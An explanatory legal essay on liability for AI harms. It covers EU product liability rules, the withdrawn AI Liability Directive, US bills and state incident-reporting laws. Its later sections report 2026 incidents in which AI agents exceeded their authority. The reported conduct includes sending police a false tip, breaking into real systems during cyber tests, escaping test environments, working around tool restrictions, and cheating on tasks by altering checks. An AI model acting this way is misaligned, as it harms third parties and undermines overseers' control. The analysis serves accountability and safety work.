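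The directive states that software is a product, whether it comes inside a device, as a download or through the cloud, so he doesn't have to argue the question that has occupied American courts in the chatbot cases. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. The preamble also excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so lawyers may still dispute whether the directive covers a chatbot that gives bad advice. It much more clearly covers the pump's dosing software.

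A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, at least for physical injuries.

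### Evidence and presumptions

The man can't inspect the pump's software, and his hospital records show only what happened to his body. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must take steps to protect trade secrets where necessary, but secrecy alone doesn't justify withholding evidence. The directive also requires courts to presume part of his case in certain situations.

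| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

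The malfunction would be obvious if the pump delivered ten times the normal dose overnight, but if it raised the dose slightly every day for a month, he would probably need the last presumption. An expert might testify that the update is a likely explanation but that nobody can trace the exact calculation inside the model. The court would then presume what he couldn't prove, and the manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that he had entered his meals wrongly.

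The directive's rule on breached safety requirements connects it to the AI Act. If the manufacturer had skipped testing that the act requires, that failure could support a presumption that the pump was defective. But the act's duties for AI in medical devices don't start until August 2028. By delaying them, the Omnibus has also delayed one way of proving a claim for compensation, though the claimant could still rely on a breach of the existing rules on medical devices.

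### Defences and the kinds of damage covered

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. This defence would have been very useful to software companies, which constantly change their products. The new directive removes it when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided this was within the manufacturer's control. If the June update caused the overdose, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the pump wasn't defective in January.

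A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could become important for AI, because a developer may claim that no known test would have revealed what its model learned. The standard is objective, so it isn't enough that the company didn't know. Courts can look at the whole period in which the company controlled the software. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances.

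A court may reduce the man's compensation if he was partly to blame, for instance because he ignored a warning, but not just because a third party contributed to the harm. If a hacker exploited a weakness that made the pump defective, the manufacturer still owes the man the full amount and can try to recover money from the hacker. This is more generous to the injured person than Florida's rule in the Tesla case.

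The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data not used for professional purposes and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. There is no longer a €500 minimum for property damage. A person generally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company.

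Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, which parliament then had to pass. In a country that misses the deadline, the man can't rely on the directive against a private company, because a directive binds only governments. Judges there would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and he might be able to sue the state for his loss.

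### Why the refused borrower can't use it

The woman who was refused a car loan has suffered none of the damage the directive covers. If she borrows €20,000 elsewhere at 9% interest instead of 5%, she pays about €800 more in the first year, which is a purely financial loss. Under the directive's preamble, such losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves create liability. The directive does cover property damage, so she could have claimed if a faulty charger had destroyed her €800 bicycle.

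This limit leaves many of the harms from hiring software, benefit systems and credit models outside the EU's new liability rules, even though the AI Act classes those systems as high-risk. Legislators had reasons for it. Strict liability for every mistaken score could make a developer pay thousands of people for errors that no reasonable precaution would prevent, and a bank is entitled to refuse a loan for many reasons.

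She can sue under discrimination law if the model disadvantages people of her ethnic origin. EU rules forbid racial discrimination in services such as banking, and once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to disprove it. Those facts will be hard to get, since she knows only about her own refusal. Data protection law also allows compensation, including for non-material harm, but she must show that somebody broke that law and that the breach caused her loss. If the problem was only carelessness in how the model treats people with short credit histories, her claim will depend on her country's ordinary fault rules, and some countries give little protection against purely financial loss.

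### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault. It would have covered any damage that national law recognised, which could include discrimination. Its main purpose was to make two parts of a claim easier to prove, without creating a new kind of liability or completely reversing the burden of proof.

A person with a plausible claim could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had broken the relevant duty of care. There was also a presumption about causation. In the loan case, it would have worked roughly like this:

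1. The woman proves that the developer broke a relevant duty, for example by training the model on unrepresentative data.
2. She shows that this probably influenced her score.
3. She proves that the score led to the refusal and that the refusal caused her loss.
4. The court presumes that the breach caused the low score, unless the developer proves otherwise.

Without the presumption, she might have to show what a properly trained model would have scored her, which could require building one.

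The proposal would have helped fewer borrowers than this suggests. According to its preamble, it didn't need to cover cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision. A bank whose loan officers formally approved each refusal could have argued that its process fit this description, even if the officers almost never disagreed with the score. A borrower would also still have had to prove fault.

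The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Trade groups for technology companies and medical device makers had lobbied for the withdrawal, arguing that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was preparing a parliamentary committee's opinion, had called the directive premature and unnecessary. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later argued that it wouldn't have produced uniform rules because each country would have implemented it differently.

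Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of giving in to industry pressure. Consumer and digital rights groups also objected. Critics understandably suspected American pressure too, because the announcement came during a Paris summit at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation of technology. The timing alone doesn't prove that this pressure decided the matter, and governments had shown little enthusiasm for the proposal well before the summit.

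Virkkunen's argument is a weak reason to have no common rules, since national rules differ more without the directive. A better argument for withdrawal is that fault is a poor basis for these claims. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor who wrote a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee in 2025, considered the proposal ineffective and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems instead. Under that rule, the woman would not have to prove carelessness, but legislators would still have to decide whether to cover financial losses like hers.

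The loss of the disclosure rule may matter most to her. From December 2027, the developer of a new credit model will have to keep signed test reports and figures on the model's accuracy for different groups, and regulators will be able to read them. Whether she can get them for a lawsuit over a careless refusal will depend largely on where she lives. An Irish court can order broad disclosure between the parties, but under German civil procedure she generally has to identify the documents she wants, which is difficult if she doesn't know they exist.

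## AI agents that act without instruction: incidents and proposed US laws

In most of the cases so far, the software did roughly what somebody wanted. Employers wanted applicants ranked, and X's users wanted the pictures Grok gave them. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and its user often sets only the goal. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' computers during tests, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Nobody at either company had asked for a real break-in or a false tip.

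### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model reached a page of PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases, and submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the text, in which the supposed witness recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

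The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, but a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8.

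- From submission to discovery: 72 days
- From discovery to notification: 9 days

The police department called the delay "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes the complaint as being about the two months Anthropic took to report the incident. But Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of that time, so the more serious criticism is that it took 72 days to notice.

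Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: submitting a sensitive form, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

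Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when a model can't finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That doesn't explain the police tip, because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic explains the tip separately, saying that Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, but it shifts attention to the people who designed the test. A company that asks a model to perform made-up tasks on real web pages should expect some made-up information to reach real people.

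Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. It also built software that blocked all the described cases in tests, though blocking known cases is much easier than blocking new ones. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation who now works at the oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

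### Agents that broke into real systems

The more serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where testers ask a model to break into a simulated target to measure how dangerous it could be. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked five organisations, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

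That news led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real systems. The search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes that case. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as severe. In all four cases, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which wasn't true.

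The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

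| Incident | Why the agent could reach real systems | Who discovered or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Police tip | The test used live web pages | Anthropic, after 72 days |
| Four Claude break-ins | A testing partner's environment was online by mistake | Anthropic, about seven months late in the January case |
| UK institute's test | The institute deliberately allowed internet access | The institute, in a report on August 4 |
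| Hugging Face | The models escaped from a test environment | OpenAI |

The people who ran the tests or built the models disclosed all these incidents. That is to their credit, but it also means that the public knows only about companies and institutes that looked for such incidents.

### What reasonable care would have required

Of the four elements of negligence, damage is the one most clearly missing in the case of the police tip. No investigator wasted time on it, and nobody was wrongly questioned. Even if detectives had spent a week on the tip, the city would probably have recovered nothing, because American courts generally don't let a government recover the cost of ordinary police work from a careless party. An innocent person arrested because of the tip would have had a much better claim.

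Victims of the break-ins may struggle to show that they were owed a duty of care. Suppose an agent gets into a small company's network during a test, and the company pays investigators $200,000 to find out what happened. If nothing was physically damaged, a court may treat the expense as a purely financial loss, for which negligence law gives little protection. Criminal law is also a poor fit, since filing a false police report or hacking a computer is generally a crime only if a person does it knowingly or intentionally.

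Causation, by contrast, is easier to prove than in the chatbot suicide cases, because the logs record each step the agent took.

Whether a company breached its duty depends on how it tested its models, what access it gave them and how it supervised them. The simplest precaution against the police tip would have been to let the model read live pages but block it from sending anything. Testing on the open web has real advantages, because pages change and a model may behave differently if it detects an artificial environment. But these advantages justify letting a model read real pages much more than letting it submit invented statements to whoever runs them.

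Writing better instructions would have taken even less effort. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. According to a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions could have prevented some of the failures, but notes that real users give ambiguous tasks every day.

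Instructions alone are not enough, however. When the UK institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks didn't fall. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a replay in which a model did stop, but only after researchers clearly stated that it had no authorisation. A careful tester would therefore forbid the action in the instructions and also block it.

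Supervision was the weakest part. Anthropic's later search shows that reviewing logs on a very large scale was feasible. Software reduced the 481 million records to 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. If each review cost one cent, Claude's reviews would have cost $92,000. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer safeguard that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The safeguard blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

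Anthropic could reply that it added these measures after learning from the incidents. That is a fair defence for some of them, since a company can't be expected to guard in January against something nobody had seen. It is weaker for the break-ins at the testing partner. Testers were asking models to attack computers with the usual cyber safeguards off, and the arrangement depended on the environment being offline. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and the partner left the environment online. Someone could have checked by trying to load a web page from inside it.

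Each organisation can still blame another. The partner configured the environment, while Anthropic supplied the model and relied on the partner. In the British case, the institute chose to leave internet access on, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time. A court could divide the fault among the organisations, but an outside victim would first have to learn which company's model had broken in and who had been running the test.

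The models have also improved. In replays of the earlier incidents, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in about 31% to 33% of runs, compared with 82% for the older model. This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic was careless with the older model, because the methods behind the improvement may not have existed when it was trained. But a developer that knows its best models still fail in almost a third of such runs can't reasonably rely on their good behaviour instead of restricting what they can access.

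### Gray Swan's comparison of rival agents

A plaintiff who can show that a competitor's product is much safer has a simple argument that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on their assigned tasks across 25 scenarios. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might alter the checks the program has to pass.

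| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In a million similar runs, the first model would cheat about 8,000 times and the last about 628,000 times. If one company's agent cheats nearly 80 times as often as another company's agent sold for the same kind of work, its developer will struggle to argue that nothing could be done. The gap between Google's two models makes that argument especially hard for Google to make, because the company evidently knew how to build an agent that cheats much less. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand pointed to one towing line that already supplied its tugs with radios, and a jury could similarly point to the developers near the top of this table.

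The developer of a worse-scoring model could argue that a model can cheat without causing harm, since many of the shortcuts might only annoy the user. It could also argue that a smaller, cheaper model may not be able to match a larger one, and that customers may accept this for the lower price. It could object to being judged by what a rival achieved months later. Finally, it could point out that some models may behave well partly because they recognise a test. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less in its replays, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested.

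Small differences between models are also hard to interpret because there were only 25 scenarios. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, each accounts for 4 percentage points of a model's score, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's could therefore come from a single scenario. But Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in at least 16, so a couple of odd scenarios can't explain their results.

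The tracker is thus good evidence that a rate far below 50% was feasible, but a rival's 0.8% is only weak evidence that a developer with a rate of 4.1% was careless. A developer's score would also have to be relevant to the injury. If an agent deletes a customer's files because it misread an instruction, its tendency to cheat on tests proves very little. How the developer responded after December may matter more than its score, because the developer can no longer claim not to know how its product compares.

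### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Comparing test results shows a court what was possible but not what the law should require. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a standard of care designed for agents. In one of its examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend.

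Heyneman had authorised the goal but not the expense. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result. Such a client generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility should normally fall on the company that let the agent make large commitments without limits. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

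Yao applies a different rule to an agent that adopts a new goal. An employer usually isn't liable when a driver abandons his deliveries to run a long personal errand, which lawyers call a frolic. By analogy, the user of a drifting agent wouldn't be liable either, but the developer would be strictly liable for designing an agent that could drift without checking back.

Under the standard, an agent meets the duty of reasonable care if its design includes four things:

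1. Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets a person's approval. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
2. When someone might rely on its advice for an important decision, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During long or sensitive tasks, it regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
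4. The company keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

If the records are missing, Yao would let a court assume the worst about the company that controlled them. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise protect itself by recording less.

The police tip would have failed the first requirement, since the form affected other people and could have had legal consequences. But the whole test was automated, so no user was there to approve anything. For unattended agents, the requirement makes sense only if the action doesn't happen without approval. The fourth requirement is also incomplete. Anthropic had a record of the tip, but it did little good until somebody found it 72 days later.

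Critics will probably object first that people stop reading approval requests. If an agent sends 60 requests a day and 59 are harmless, most users will soon approve them without reading. Yao acknowledges this risk and says the standard needs testing on real users. Narrowing the list of high-risk actions would help, because almost any email affects a third party.

Developers may also object that the standard is expensive and that an agent that constantly asks permission defeats the purpose of having one. Yao would let users relax the controls after a clear warning, and would count that choice against them if something went wrong. But users can't waive other people's rights. In another of his examples, an agent whose code contribution had been rejected published a personal attack on the software's maintainer, who had never agreed to the agent's settings.

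A more basic objection is that the standard is based on an agent's features, not its behaviour. A model that cheats in half its runs could have all four features while one that cheats in 1% lacks some. Yao sees this as an advantage, because a judge can check whether an approval screen exists without understanding machine learning. It would be better to use both kinds of evidence, since having a feature doesn't prove that it works.

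It is also unclear how the requirements apply when agents direct other agents. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy large amounts of protected material without anyone's approval. A useful standard would have to make the first agent pass its limits on to the others and keep records that connect them.

### Four proposals before Congress

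As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes its contents.

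| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can block a model | Who is liable | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | A system set up under the new regulator, without binding federal safety standards | The government | Presumably as under existing law | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | A system set up under the new regulator | The government, whose approval an advanced model needs before release | Presumably as under existing law | Stronger state laws remain |
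| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Developers, for unintended actions against third parties | Stronger state laws remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | The government, if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Presumably as under existing law | Overrides some state laws |

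The MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer, which can't release an advanced model until the government agrees, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to prove an emergency. Requiring the government to go to court addresses the reasonable concern that an official might block a company's model for political reasons. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model that nobody has used yet. None of the 2026 incidents would have met it, and the evidence of a danger will often be in the company's files.

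Using unlicensed evaluators has a similar weakness. New York doesn't license auditors of hiring software, and state officials found possible problems with the auditors' independence and the quality of their work. Licensing could also go wrong if the only people with enough expertise to get a licence have just left the companies they would examine.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Like any company that drafts rules for its own industry, Anthropic has an interest in the result, though a single national rule would also spare smaller developers from complying with many different state rules.

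Approval before release would not have stopped these incidents, because they happened in tests, some on unreleased models. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and was not among the most advanced models. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to preventing such incidents, because evaluators working inside a company could ask whether its test environments are really offline and who reads the logs. Those evaluators could also become too friendly with the staff they work beside, so someone outside the company would have to check their work.

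The draft's liability rule would help the small company with the $200,000 bill. Taken at face value, it would require a victim to prove only that the model acted against them in a way nobody intended, not that the developer was careless. The rule's reach depends largely on how Congress defines "unintended". If it means that the developer didn't want the result, the rule covers nearly every accident, but if it means that no human asked for the act, a developer might escape liability by pointing to a user's vague instruction. The draft should also specify whether purely financial losses count and who pays when a testing partner made the mistake.

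The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it. The FRONTIER Act may be easier to pass because it sets no binding federal safety standards, but without them the regulator would find it harder to say what a company had done wrong.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California is one of two states that have already passed laws in this area. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert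 an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its duties start on January 1, 2027, so only California's apply to developers today.

If these deadlines had applied to the police tip, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's deadline but not New York's. The 72 days before Anthropic noticed the incident wouldn't have counted under either law, because neither state starts counting when the incident happens. A developer that rarely reads its logs will therefore seldom miss a deadline, since it will notice few incidents to report.

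The tip wouldn't have qualified as a critical safety incident in any case. California's definition includes death or bodily injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. New York's amended definition is similar. The provision closest to the break-ins covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. A small model such as Haiku 4.5 may also have used too little computing power to be covered.

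Legislators had a reason to set a high bar for reporting, because an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important one. Aviation regulators manage this by collecting reports of minor incidents separately from reports of accidents. They collect the minor ones because a mistake that nearly caused a crash may later cause one. Similarly, an agent that sends a false statement to the police and one that sends a false alarm to a power company may have the same fault. A short, confidential report of every unauthorised action against a real system would let someone notice the pattern before anyone is hurt.

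### Whether courts can manage without new statutes

Yao argues that the common law already has most of the ideas needed for cases involving AI agents. Judges have long decided who controlled a contractor, who relied on whose advice and when an employee went beyond his job. He thinks they mainly lack a way to apply these ideas to a record of what a person and an AI agent did. California has removed one obstacle by not accepting an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence.

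Yao's argument is convincing for injuries that courts already recognise. If an agent controlling a warehouse robot ignores a stop command and breaks a worker's leg, a court can ask whether the developer tested that command without needing a new legal theory. Judges can also adapt the standard of care as better safeguards appear, whereas a statute that requires a particular safeguard may be out of date before it takes effect.

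Existing law is much less adequate for the incidents of 2026. A court can't hear a negligence case about a near miss, and it may refuse one about a purely financial loss. It could extend the duty of care, but only if a victim sues, refuses to settle and wins on appeal. Litigation is also slow, and the Workday case is already three years old. Courts also can't send an inspector into a laboratory before anything has gone wrong. New statutes are therefore needed more to provide access, require reporting and establish which types of loss count than to define carelessness, which judges do fairly well.

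A law may never take effect even after it passes, as Colorado's AI Act showed. Courts would be unwise to wait for Congress, and Congress could leave most questions of fault to them.

There is a good case for applying strict liability to dangerous tests. When a developer removes a model's safeguards and asks it to attack computers, the developer and its partners choose the risk, and companies outside the test get no direct benefit. Courts already impose strict liability for a similar risk, storing explosives in a town. The main objection is that developers discover dangerous abilities through such tests, so making them more expensive could lead to fewer of them. Companies might also become less willing to disclose what they find. But testers can avoid most of the cost by keeping the environment offline, and the risk that companies would hide break-ins to save money is a reason to make reporting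 compulsory.

An injured company also needs someone who can pay. A small developer may go bankrupt, and Yao acknowledges that his framework identifies who is responsible but doesn't ensure that victims are paid. One solution is compulsory insurance, which has a distant precedent in Roman law. Mukherjee and Chang describe how a master who let an enslaved person trade with a separate fund was liable for those dealings up to the fund's value, or in full if he had ordered the transaction. The modern equivalent would be insurance that covers harm caused by an AI agent up to a fixed sum, regardless of fault, with unlimited liability for anyone who had been careless.

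Insurance can also encourage care, if the insurer charges riskier developers more. Suppose that one in 10,000 instances of cheating causes a $50,000 loss. In a million runs, Gray Swan's figures would imply:

- At a cheating rate of 0.8%: 8,000 ÷ 10,000 × $50,000 = $40,000 in expected losses
- At a cheating rate of 62.8%: 628,000 ÷ 10,000 × $50,000 = $3.14 million in expected losses

A developer charged the second premium would have a strong reason to fix its model, without any official telling it how. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would weaken that reason, because careful developers would be paying for careless ones.

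Insurers can set prices like these only if they know how often an agent's mistake leads to a loss, and nobody knows that yet. They are used to car accidents, which mostly happen one at a time, but a flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers at once. An insurer that had covered them all might be unable to pay. The government would probably have to help cover losses on that scale, as it does for some terrorism risks, which would give it its own financial reason to inspect the developers.
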